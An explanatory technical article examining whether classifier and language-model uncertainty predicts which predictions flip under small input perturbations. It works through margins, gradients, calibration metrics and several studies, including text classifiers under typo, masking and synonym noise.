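# Model uncertainty as an indicator of local instability under input perturbation

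## What model uncertainty and local instability mean, and how to test one against the other

Classifiers and language models assign probabilities to their possible outputs. Model uncertainty measures how widely those probabilities, or several answers to the same input, are spread over the alternatives. Local instability measures how much the output changes when someone alters a particular input slightly, for instance by misspelling a word or adding faint noise to a photograph. Engineers often treat high uncertainty as a warning of instability because they expect an answer with a probability of 55 per cent to change more easily than one with a probability of 99 per cent.

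If uncertainty indicates local instability, using it as a test saves a lot of work. Some measures of uncertainty need only a single run of the model, whereas measuring instability directly requires running many altered copies of every input and checking that the alterations preserved its meaning. A hospital could pass the uncertain answers to a clinician without running any altered copies. But in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) added noise to the inputs of five pre-trained language models and concluded that uncertainty does not always indicate local instability faithfully. They also made the independent claim that weak robustness can itself carry information about a model's performance.

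### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, which engineers call a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses that probability as the model's confidence. A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary each time it produces a token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

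Maximum probability ignores how the remaining probability divides among the other classes. Entropy takes all of them into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at $\log K$, when all classes are equally probable. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive, neutral and negative, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy is then 0.83 (using natural logarithms), out of a maximum of 1.10. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 raise the top class's probability to 0.94 and lower the entropy to 0.27. The margin, which is the gap in logits between the predicted class and the runner-up, grows from 1 to 3. The next section covers how the margin relates to stability.

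The absolute size of these numbers means little by itself, because engineers often rescale it by dividing all the logits by a constant, the temperature, to bring confidence into line with accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a temperature near zero pushes all the probability onto the top class, while a very high temperature makes the distribution uniform. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the entropy to 0.44. The order of the classes stays the same, so, as *MOMO* (2021), a paper on sorting medical images, notes, temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but never its predictions. This holds for both the original and the altered input, so an engineer can nearly halve the entropy of a prediction without affecting whether the alteration changes the answer. Any information that uncertainty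 gives about instability must therefore come from how it differs between inputs.

### Other measures of uncertainty

Measuring uncertainty over an answer of many tokens requires combining the token probabilities. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses mean token entropy, which averages the entropy over the steps of the answer. It also uses measures based on the most probable token and on its lead over the second. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability, then uses the average, the largest value, or, on multiple-choice questions, only the value for the chosen option's letter.

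Another approach is to run the model several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens and see whether the answers agree. Fazla and colleagues draw ten responses per question. If seven choose option A, two choose B and one chooses C, the disagreement score is 0.3, the share outside the majority. Semantic entropy groups the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer, and takes the entropy over the groups, which is 0.80 for the same ten responses. Both measures can miss a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, gave the same invented name across ten samples for 68.4 per cent of their confident errors. Repeated sampling also doesn't change the input, so it measures uncertainty but doesn't test local instability.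 A later section covers methods that compute uncertainty across paraphrases of a question.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also describe a variant in which the prompt asks the model whether its answer is true, and the researcher reads the probability of the token "True". A written number need not match the probabilities inside the model. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, collects such numbers and treats them only as reported signals that may not match how often the answers are correct.

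Monte Carlo dropout disturbs the model by switching off some of a network's units at random. Dropout is usually used only during training. Leaving it on afterwards produces a slightly different network at each run, and the researcher measures how much the predictions vary. Marjanović and colleagues use an entropy computed this way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more training would not remove it. Different perturbations can affect the two separately. In the larger models tested in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), wrong labels on the examples in a prompt mainly raised aleatoric uncertainty, while unfamiliar questions mainly raised epistemic uncertainty. In small models, the two changed together.

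A formula that Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, apply to altered copies of a model isolates the disagreement among them. With $S$ copies, whose average prediction is $\bar{p}$, the mutual information is

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p^{(s)})$$

Suppose one copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, but each copy has an entropy of 0.33, which leaves a mutual information of 0.37. Two copies that both give 0.5 have the same average but a mutual information of zero. Kim and colleagues treat mutual information as a measure of disagreement rather than of epistemic uncertainty, because entropy-based ways of separating the two kinds of uncertainty face formal objections.

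### Measuring local instability

Work on verifying neural networks starts from a strict definition of local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a classifier as locally robust at an input if it predicts the same class for every input within a given distance. This is a yes-or-no property, so a single nearby input with a different predicted class is enough to violate it. Experiments that compare instability with uncertainty usually need a graded measure, and three are common.

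One measure of local instability is the share of perturbations that cause a flip, meaning a change in the predicted answer. If 3 of 20 misspelled versions of a review change its predicted class, the share is 0.15. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure the complement, the fraction of nearby points that keep the same prediction. They argue that the strict definition, which an input fails if even one nearby point changes the prediction, hides real differences in vulnerability because it treats an input with one such point the same as an input with thousands.

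The average change in the output distribution also counts changes that don't flip the prediction. A simple version is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. In a two-class problem, if the predicted class's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the change is 0.35 and the prediction stays the same, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is a change of only 0.02 but flips the prediction. Two experiments can therefore rank the same inputs in opposite orders if one counts flips and the other averages the change.

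The smallest change that flips a prediction can be measured as a distance. To estimate it for images, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, start with a heavily altered picture that the classifier already assigns to another class. They move it back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the new class, and then measure the average pixel difference that remains. This can overestimate the true minimum but not underestimate it, since a better search might find a smaller change. Text has no equally natural distance, because it is hard to say whether a typo or a synonym is the smaller change. This is one reason to count flips in experiments on language.

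None of these measures refers to the correct answer, so a flip is not necessarily an error. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) uses a definition that requires all inputs in the neighbourhood to receive one fixed label, which makes sense only if that label is correct for all of them. Real perturbations sometimes change the correct label. In an example from Marjanović and colleagues, synonym replacement turns "an artful intelligent film" into "an disingenous sound film" (sic), and a classifier that changed from positive to negative might have read the new sentence correctly. In one of the tests by Fazla and colleagues, the perturbation replaces the correct option with "None of the options is correct", so a good model has to change its answer. A flip can also correct a mistake, and Bennette and colleagues count any change of prediction, including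 a change to the true label.

### Three questions and their tests

To test whether baseline uncertainty, the uncertainty on the original input, predicts which answers will flip, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flipped answer had higher baseline uncertainty than a randomly chosen stable answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two flipped answers had uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three stable answers had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Papers throughout the literature also use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, but a high value on that task is no evidence about flips. When instability is a quantity rather than a yes or no, researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation, which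 compares how uncertainty and instability rank the inputs and runs from −1 to 1.

Does uncertainty rise as perturbation lowers accuracy? This concerns the level of uncertainty after the change, and researchers usually test it through calibration. Guo and colleagues explain calibration by example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

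$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5 under perturbation and confidence stays at 0.8, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.3. Such an increase is evidence that the model's uncertainty did not rise enough to match the drop in accuracy.

Changes in ECE need careful interpretation, however. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If a model has a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8, a perturbation that lowers its accuracy to 0.6 would improve its ECE even though its uncertainty had not changed. Entropies and similar scores are not probabilities, so Fazla and colleagues have to rescale them to the range from 0 to 1 before computing ECE, and the result depends partly on the rescaling. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator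 that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for correctness was at chance. A report of a change in ECE should also include average uncertainty and accuracy before and after the perturbation.

A plain correlation between fragility under perturbation and error cannot show whether fragility predicts errors once uncertainty is accounted for, because uncertain answers tend to be both fragile and wrong. Kim and colleagues, who apply the perturbation inside the model, fit a regression that predicts each answer's fragility from its probability and entropy, then apply it to held-out answers. The residual is the fragility that uncertainty does not explain. If the residual ranks wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC over 0.5, fragility carries information that probability and entropy lack. This control is necessary because their unweighted measure of fragility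 can closely track ordinary entropy, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 on one set of reading-comprehension questions.

Bennette and colleagues make a similar comparison with a different method. They fit a curve for how much change an image should need, at each level of confidence, to alter its prediction, and select the images that need much less. They then divide the number of errors among those images by the number that the confidences imply. Fifty predictions at a confidence of 0.9 should contain 5 errors, so finding 15 gives a ratio of 3. They also run a random search, because an overconfident classifier would have a ratio above one even for images picked at random. Okutomi holds confidence roughly fixed and checks whether confident wrong answers are more sensitive than confident right ones. They are not necessarily more sensitive, since a wrong prediction can also be stable under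 perturbation.

### How the answers can differ

Fazla and colleagues found such a split in clinical image questions. Uncertainty mostly didn't rise enough when they removed the correct option, but baseline uncertainty still gave some indication of which correct answers would flip. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers 200 five-option questions, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6. It gets 90 of the first half right and 60 of the second, so its ECE is zero. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning flips 60 answers.

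| Baseline confidence | Right, kept | Right, flipped | Wrong, kept | Wrong, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Baseline uncertainty predicts the flips reasonably well. Only 10 of the confident answers change, compared with 50 of the less confident ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.74 when ties count as half. If every flip lands on a wrong option and the confidences don't change, accuracy drops from 75 to 55.5 per cent and the ECE rises from zero to 0.195, because uncertainty has not risen as accuracy fell. If the confidences instead fall to 0.81 and 0.30, the ECE stays at zero with the same flips.

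Of the 60 answers that flipped, 35 per cent were wrong to begin with, against 21 per cent of the rest. The whole difference comes from confidence. Within each row of the table, right and wrong answers flip at the same rate, 10 per cent in the upper row and 50 per cent in the lower, so a residual test would show no effect. If the ten flips in the upper row all fell on its ten wrong answers, the AUROC for predicting flips from confidence would still be 0.74, but a flip at a confidence of 0.9 would identify an error every time, which confidence alone could not do.

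## Why a confident prediction can still be unstable

A prediction flips when its margin falls to zero. How far the input must move before that happens depends on the initial size of the margin and how fast it shrinks as the input moves. Confidence indicates only the initial size, so a confident prediction can still flip after a small change to the input if its margin shrinks quickly.

### Margin and slope

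For a model with two classes, let $m(x)$ be the logit margin at input $x$. The softmax then reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

so the confidence and the entropy both depend on the margin alone. For a small change $\delta$ to the input, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new margin with a straight line:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla m(x)$ lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate of the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. The margin falls fastest when $\delta$ points directly against the gradient, and a step of length $r$ in that direction lowers it by $r\,\|\nabla m(x)\|$. Setting the new margin to zero gives the distance to the nearest flip:

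$$d(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}$$

Suppose input A has a margin of 4 and a slope (the length of the gradient) of 20, while input B has a margin of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.98 on A and 0.62 on B. Yet the more confident prediction, on A, flips after a change of length 0.2, which is a fifth of the change needed to flip the prediction on B (1.0).

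Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it changes neither the predictions nor the distance to a flip. A temperature of $T$ divides both the margin and the slope by $T$, so $T$ cancels in the formula for $d$. The table shows both inputs before and after raising the temperature to 4.

| Input | Temperature | Margin | Slope | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Distance to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
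| A | 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

### When confidence gives the right order

If two inputs have the same slope, the one with the smaller margin flips first, so uncertainty ranks them correctly. Unequal slopes reverse the order only if they differ by a larger factor than the margins do. A's margin is 8 times B's, but its slope is 40 times B's, so A flips first. How well uncertainty indicates instability therefore depends on how much slopes vary between the inputs a model receives.

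In a linear model with two classes the slope is the same everywhere, and confidence ranks every input perfectly. Additional classes complicate this. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the distance from a network's last internal representation to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the weights that produce their logits:

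$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

The formula is exact because the last layer is linear, but each pair of classes has its own denominator. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a denominator of 1, its boundary is at distance 2. If a third class trails by 3 with a denominator of 3, its boundary is at distance 1, so it is closer than the runner-up's. Confidence also determines the margin only when there are two classes. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both have a margin of 1, but their top probabilities are 0.67 and 0.58.

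The slope varies because the earlier layers of a deep network stretch some regions of the input space more than others. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as distance to a flip. They prove that a cutoff on the margin can perfectly separate fragile from robust inputs at every chosen distance if and only if the model is margin-consistent. For example, no cutoff works for inputs A and B at a distance of 0.5. A counts as fragile and B as robust, but any cutoff high enough to catch A's margin of 4 also catches B's margin of 0.5.

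Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that alter the prediction. They attacked 10,000 test images to estimate each one's distance to a flip, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was at least 0.68 in 30 of the models. The highest was 0.85, which means that about 92 per cent of image pairs came out in the same order. In those 30 models, the margin had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 for identifying images whose predictions could be flipped by a change of 8/255 per pixel. The other two models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43 and AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.83.

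Slopes can be regular enough for the margin to work very well, but similar training does not ensure this. The two weaker models still contained information about stability. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to use each model's internal representation, instead of its logits, to predict the distance to the boundary, the AUROCs rose to 0.88 and 0.94. These results do not automatically extend to ordinary classifiers, because in a model without such training, nearly every image may lie close to a boundary, leaving hardly any robust images to separate from the fragile ones.

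A known upper limit on the slope guarantees a safe distance for each input, but these distances don't reliably rank inputs by stability. If the slope never exceeds $L$, no change shorter than $m/L$ can flip the prediction. With a limit of 20, A is guaranteed safe up to 0.2 and B up to 0.025. But B's true distance to a flip is 40 times its guaranteed one, which makes it larger than A's.

### Random changes, worst cases and curvature

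The formula for $d$ assumes that the perturbation points in the most damaging direction. An attacker searches for that direction, but random noise in high dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to it. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the typical cosine is about 1/55. The noise is also as likely to raise the margin as to lower it.

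If A were such an image and its margin were linear, a deliberate change of length 0.2 would flip the prediction. Spread evenly, that change is less than one step per pixel on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Random noise would need a length of about 11 to flip the prediction in 16 per cent of draws. An experimenter who added random noise of length 1 would see no flips and record A as stable, even though a deliberate change a fifth as long would flip the prediction.

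If the margin is linear, inputs rank in the same order of robustness to random noise and to deliberate attacks, because the factor of 55 applies to all of them. The two rankings can differ when the boundary is curved. Ngnawé and colleagues note that two inputs can be equally far from the boundary but have different shares of their surroundings on the wrong side of it. An attacker can target a narrow region of the other class near an input even though random noise rarely hits it, whereas a broad region at the same distance affects many directions. The average-case robustness of Han and colleagues directly measures the share of an input's surroundings on the wrong side.

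Typos and paraphrases move the input in a limited set of directions, which are neither random nor chosen to do the most damage. Only the slope along those directions matters. If A's margin is steep only in a direction that no typo or paraphrase takes, A can be stable in practice despite its slope of 20.

The straight-line approximation can also overestimate or underestimate how far an input must move before the prediction flips. Suppose the margin after a step of length $t$ is $4 - 100t^2$. Its slope at the start is zero, so the formula gives an infinite distance, but the prediction flips at $t = 0.2$. If the margin is instead $2 + 2e^{-10t}$, it starts at 4 and initially falls at a rate of 20, so the estimated distance is 0.2. But this margin never drops below 2, so the prediction never flips in that direction. The approximation is most reliable for very small changes, and replacing a word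 in a prompt is often not a small change to a language model.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the Taylor expansion to language models. Text doesn't vary continuously, so they work with the hidden state, the vector of numbers that a layer of the model computes from the prompt. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of a target token $y$, usually the letter of the correct option. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the product of two vectors to the product of their lengths, which gives

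$$\left|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right| \;\lesssim\; \left\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|h_1 - h_0\right\|$$

The bound was computed for 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, then paraphrases. Within each family of models, the average bound rose with PromptSensiScore, a measure of how much correctness varies between wordings.

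Liu and Chu conclude that models are sensitive to wording because they separate equivalent prompts instead of clustering them. A high bound allows a large change in probability but does not guarantee one. The change reaches the bound only if the hidden state moves exactly along the gradient, and in a space with thousands of dimensions most movements are nearly perpendicular to it.

The bound can also be too low. For a two-class model, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $1-p$, which is 0.018 for input A. This reduces A's slope from 20 to 0.36, so for a step of 0.2 the formula gives a maximum change of 0.07 in the log probability. That step actually lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.5, which changes the log probability by 0.67, more than nine times the bound. The error occurs even though A's margin is perfectly linear, because as the margin shrinks, the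 log probability falls slowly at first and then quickly. A strict bound would use the largest gradient anywhere between the two hidden states. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a first-order expansion may introduce errors, which could be large over a distance of 70.

They also tested the cause by overwriting the hidden state of one prompt with that of its equivalent and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of school science questions, the log probabilities for equivalent prompts differed by an average of 2.49 without the intervention, a twelvefold difference in probability. Overwriting reduced the average to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. The difference shrank in all 11 models. This is good evidence that differences between hidden states carry the effect of wording to the output. It is weaker evidence for the Taylor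 bound, since copying more of one computation into another should bring their outputs closer under almost any explanation.

### A measure of robustness at the last layer

The Token Constraint Bound, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose, estimates how far a language model's final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. The calculation uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each token's probability changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. Dividing $\epsilon$ by the overall size of that table gives

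$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2}}$$

where $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is its vector of output weights and $\mu$ is the average of those vectors, weighted by probability. The measure is small if tokens with substantial probability have widely separated vectors.

The measure can capture little of the difference between A and B. With only two possible tokens, the denominator simplifies to $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|$. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the measure varies only with confidence. It misses any difference in slope that arises in the earlier layers, between the prompt and the final hidden state. With a larger vocabulary, the measure also reflects which tokens compete, but still not how far a typo would move the hidden state.

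The measure also limits how much the probabilities change, but a change within that limit can still flip the prediction. Liu and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 1 throughout because, they argue, only relative values matter for their comparisons. With two tokens, a shift from probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to an even split has a length of only 0.68, so a confident prediction can reach the point of flipping well within the tolerance.

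In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the measure tracked different properties at different levels of confidence. Across 309 varied prompts, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability and −0.40 with the logit margin, so flatter, less certain distributions scored as more stable. This is because spreading probability over many tokens makes each $o_i^2$ in the formula tiny. But if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.0011 and 0.0010, a very slight shift can swap their order while the distribution as a whole hardly changes. On 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, the correlation with the effective number of tokens fell to 0.08 and the correlation with the margin rose to 0.62.

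Liu and colleagues also rearranged the output vectors while keeping the probabilities fixed. Clustering the competing tokens' vectors raised the measure and dispersing them lowered it for 90 per cent of prompts. This confirms that two equally confident predictions can have different values of the measure, but the experiment only recalculates the formula and does not check it against reworded prompts.

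Liu and colleagues come closest to such a check when they compare prompts before and after improvement under perturbation, but they describe the figures in their main table as "illustrative of observed trends". In a separate comparison, they report a worst-case accuracy of 0.65 for prompts selected with the help of the measure, against 0.40 for prompts selected by the probability of the right answer. They optimised the better prompts for accuracy as well, so the gain can't be credited to the measure alone.

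One case shows that stability does not guarantee correctness. Adding the clarification "7 days" to an arithmetic problem cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while the stability measure rose from 8 to 47. With a different prompt that contained no worked examples, the measure reached about 49,000, and the answer was still wrong.

### Subtracting uncertainty from sensitivity

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score for the mismatch in input A, where the output changes more than its low uncertainty would suggest:

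$$\mathrm{SUA}(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

$S(x)$ is the average divergence between the output distribution on the original input and the distributions on perturbed copies, $H(x)$ is the entropy on the original input, and $\lambda$ sets how much entropy offsets a given amount of sensitivity. A positive score means the prediction is more sensitive than its uncertainty accounts for. Computing the score requires running the model on the perturbed copies, four per input by default, whereas uncertainty is attractive as a test because it avoids those runs.

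The score also depends on temperature. Suppose that every perturbation of A halves its margin from 4 to 2, and that divergence is half the sum of absolute differences in probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the sensitivity is 0.10 and the entropy 0.09, for a score of 0.01. Raising the temperature to 4 changes the sensitivity to 0.11 and the entropy to 0.58, so the score drops to −0.47 and the warning disappears, even though no predicted class changes.

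The main theorem in the preprint claims that the score limits the worst-case risk under perturbation, $R^{\mathrm{rob}}$. It starts from a bound that uses the largest divergence over all permitted perturbations:

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(x) \le R(x) + L \sup_{x'} D(x,x') - \psi(H(x)) + \kappa(x)$$

Here $R$ is the risk on the original input, $L$ converts divergence into risk, $\psi$ is a non-negative function of entropy, and $\kappa$ is a correction that vanishes if the model's distribution matches the true one. The theorem then moves to a bound that uses the score:

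$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(x) \le R(x) + L\,\mathrm{SUA}(x) + \kappa(x)$$

This step is invalid. It replaces the largest divergence with the average, which can only be the same or smaller. It also replaces the subtracted term $\psi(H)$ with $\lambda H$, which the theorem assumes is at least as large (taking $L=1$, the value for ordinary error and this divergence). Both substitutions can lower the right-hand side, and an upper bound does not imply a lower one. The written proof reverses both inequalities, which makes the step look valid. For instance, it infers $-\psi(H) \le -\lambda H$ from $\lambda H \ge \psi(H)$.

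A model that outputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for every input near $x$ is a simple counterexample to the theorem. If those are also the true probabilities, the risk is 0.4 with or without perturbation, the sensitivity is zero and the entropy is 0.67. With $\lambda = 1$, the theorem implies that the worst-case risk is below −0.27, when it is actually 0.4.

When the preprint averages over inputs, it counts only positive scores. This avoids that absurdity, but a score averaged over perturbations can still be far below the worst-case risk. Suppose a model is certain and correct on the original input, and one perturbation in a hundred lowers its probability for the correct answer to 0.5 while the rest have no effect. The worst-case risk is 0.5, but the score is only 0.005. The preprint's guarantee for a system that declines to answer when the score is high relies on the same inequality, so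 it fails too.

The starting bound also has a gap, because its proof adds and subtracts $\psi(H)$ and later drops the added copy. In the example with constant output, the bound therefore holds only if $\psi(H)$ is zero. Even a corrected theorem would give little information about mistakes, because Hiremath and Hiremath calculate risk as if the right answer were drawn from the model's own distribution. If a prediction flips from 98 per cent confidence in the right answer to 98 per cent confidence in a wrong one, its calculated risk is 0.02 both before and after.

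The score might still work as a rule of thumb, but that would need experimental support. The preprint reports results for question answering, inference between sentences and topic classification, but doesn't name the model or datasets or give the number of examples. It also doesn't establish that anyone ran the experiments, so its tables are not evidence that the score predicts errors better than entropy does.

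## Text classifiers given misspelled, masked and replaced words

Marjanović and colleagues corrupted texts a few words at a time and recorded how classifiers' accuracy and uncertainty changed. The results support their conclusion that uncertainty is not always a faithful indicator of local instability, if "uncertainty" means the average over a dataset. The evidence for their other conclusion, that weakened robustness adds information about performance, is much weaker, because they measured the robustness of explanations, not predictions, and didn't test whether it reveals errors that uncertainty misses.

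### The experiment

The experiments used five pre-trained language models, fine-tuned as classifiers. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have 110 to 125 million parameters and process a whole text at once. GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M have about 350 million and process text from left to right. On unaltered text, the models correctly classified 91 to 96 per cent of film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset), 91 to 94 per cent of tweets by sentiment (SemEval-2013), and only 66 to 70 per cent of social media posts by whether they contained hate speech (HateXplain). The test texts also had to be ones in which people had marked the words that mattered, which left 1,659 tweets, 1,142 posts and only 62 film-review sentences.

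The experiment used seven types of noise:

| Noise | What happens to a chosen word | "artful" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A token that stands for a hidden word replaces it | the mask token |
| Unknown word | A token that stands for an unrecognised word replaces it | the unknown-word token |
| Insertion | It gains a random character | artfuVl |
| Random replacement | One character changes at random | artfjl |
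| Keyboard typo | One character changes to a neighbour on the keyboard | artdul |
| Character substitution ("l33t") | Similar-looking digits and symbols replace its letters | @r7fu1 |
| Synonym | A related word replaces it | disingenous (sic) |

Each type of alteration was applied at eight levels, from 5 to 95 per cent of the words, and in three orders. One order was random, one started with the words people had highlighted, and one started with the words whose replacement should affect the model most, according to its gradients. This gives up to 168 altered versions of every text.

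Some of these versions are identical to the original, because at the 5 per cent level a text of fewer than 20 words stays unmodified. The review sentence that contains "artful" has only 13. The synonym condition is also hard to interpret. Marjanović and colleagues write that they could replace only about 16.2 per cent of the words in the film-review texts. If so, replacement stopped well short of the higher levels, which would make it look less harmful than it is. But the paper's next sentence describes the words in question as mainly rare words and slang, so the figure may instead be the share of words that have no synonym.

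### Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

A saliency map scores each word in a text by its influence on the prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient of the predicted class's probability. A confident model can have very small gradients even for decisive words, because once the probability is near 1, more evidence hardly changes it.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

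$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

$F$ is the probability of the predicted class, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Suppose two words contribute 3 and 1 to the logit margin when present and nothing when absent. With both present, the margin is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The plain gradients are 0.05 and 0.02. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.36 and 0.12, which add up to 0.48, the rise in probability from 0.50 at the baseline.

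Marjanović and colleagues compared this method with three others. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the input with random noise added, Guided Backpropagation ignores negative values while computing the gradients, and InputXGradient multiplies each gradient by the input value.

They scored the maps for plausibility and robustness. Plausibility is the agreement between a map and the human highlights, measured by mean average precision. If people highlighted two words and the map ranks them first and third, the average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. Robustness is the Pearson correlation between a text's map at 5 per cent noise and its map without noise. Including film-review sentences too short to change at this noise level in the average would make the maps look more robust than they are.

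### Accuracy fell faster than uncertainty rose

All seven types of noise lowered accuracy. Synonyms and keyboard typos usually lowered it the least, and masking lowered it the most. Damaging the highlighted words first lowered accuracy more than the other two orders, except at very high noise levels. The gradient-based order lowered accuracy more than random choice mainly at the 5 per cent noise level.

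Uncertainty usually also rose, but often by too little to reflect the drop in accuracy. The clearest example is l33t noise in film reviews, which cut BERT's accuracy steeply but barely raised the entropy of its softmax output or of its Monte Carlo dropout predictions, if at all. RoBERTa's uncertainty generally rose only slightly under noise, even though its accuracy on the same reviews fell about as much as the other models' accuracy did.

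On HateXplain, masking, unknown-word tokens and l33t noise lowered uncertainty in every model except GPT-2, even though accuracy fell. Marjanović and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to associate l33t spelling with particular classes, because people use it to disguise insults. Their checks provide little support for this. Words that mix letters and digits made up between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent of the words in each class, and the saliency maps did not show the altered words to be especially important. Another possibility is that the models confidently assign most unreadable posts to a single class, which could be checked by counting the predictions for each class.

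These results show that average uncertainty can fail to track a drop in accuracy. Baseline uncertainty can still predict which texts will flip even when uncertainty doesn't rise under perturbation, as in the earlier example of 200 questions, but these results don't show whether it does here. A test for BERT under l33t noise would compare the baseline entropies of the texts that flipped with those of the texts that didn't.

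The drop in accuracy can also understate the number of predictions that flipped. If accuracy falls from 92 to 72 per cent in a two-class task, at least 20 per cent of the predictions must have changed. If 4 per cent changed from wrong to right, then 24 per cent changed from right to wrong, and 28 per cent changed in total.

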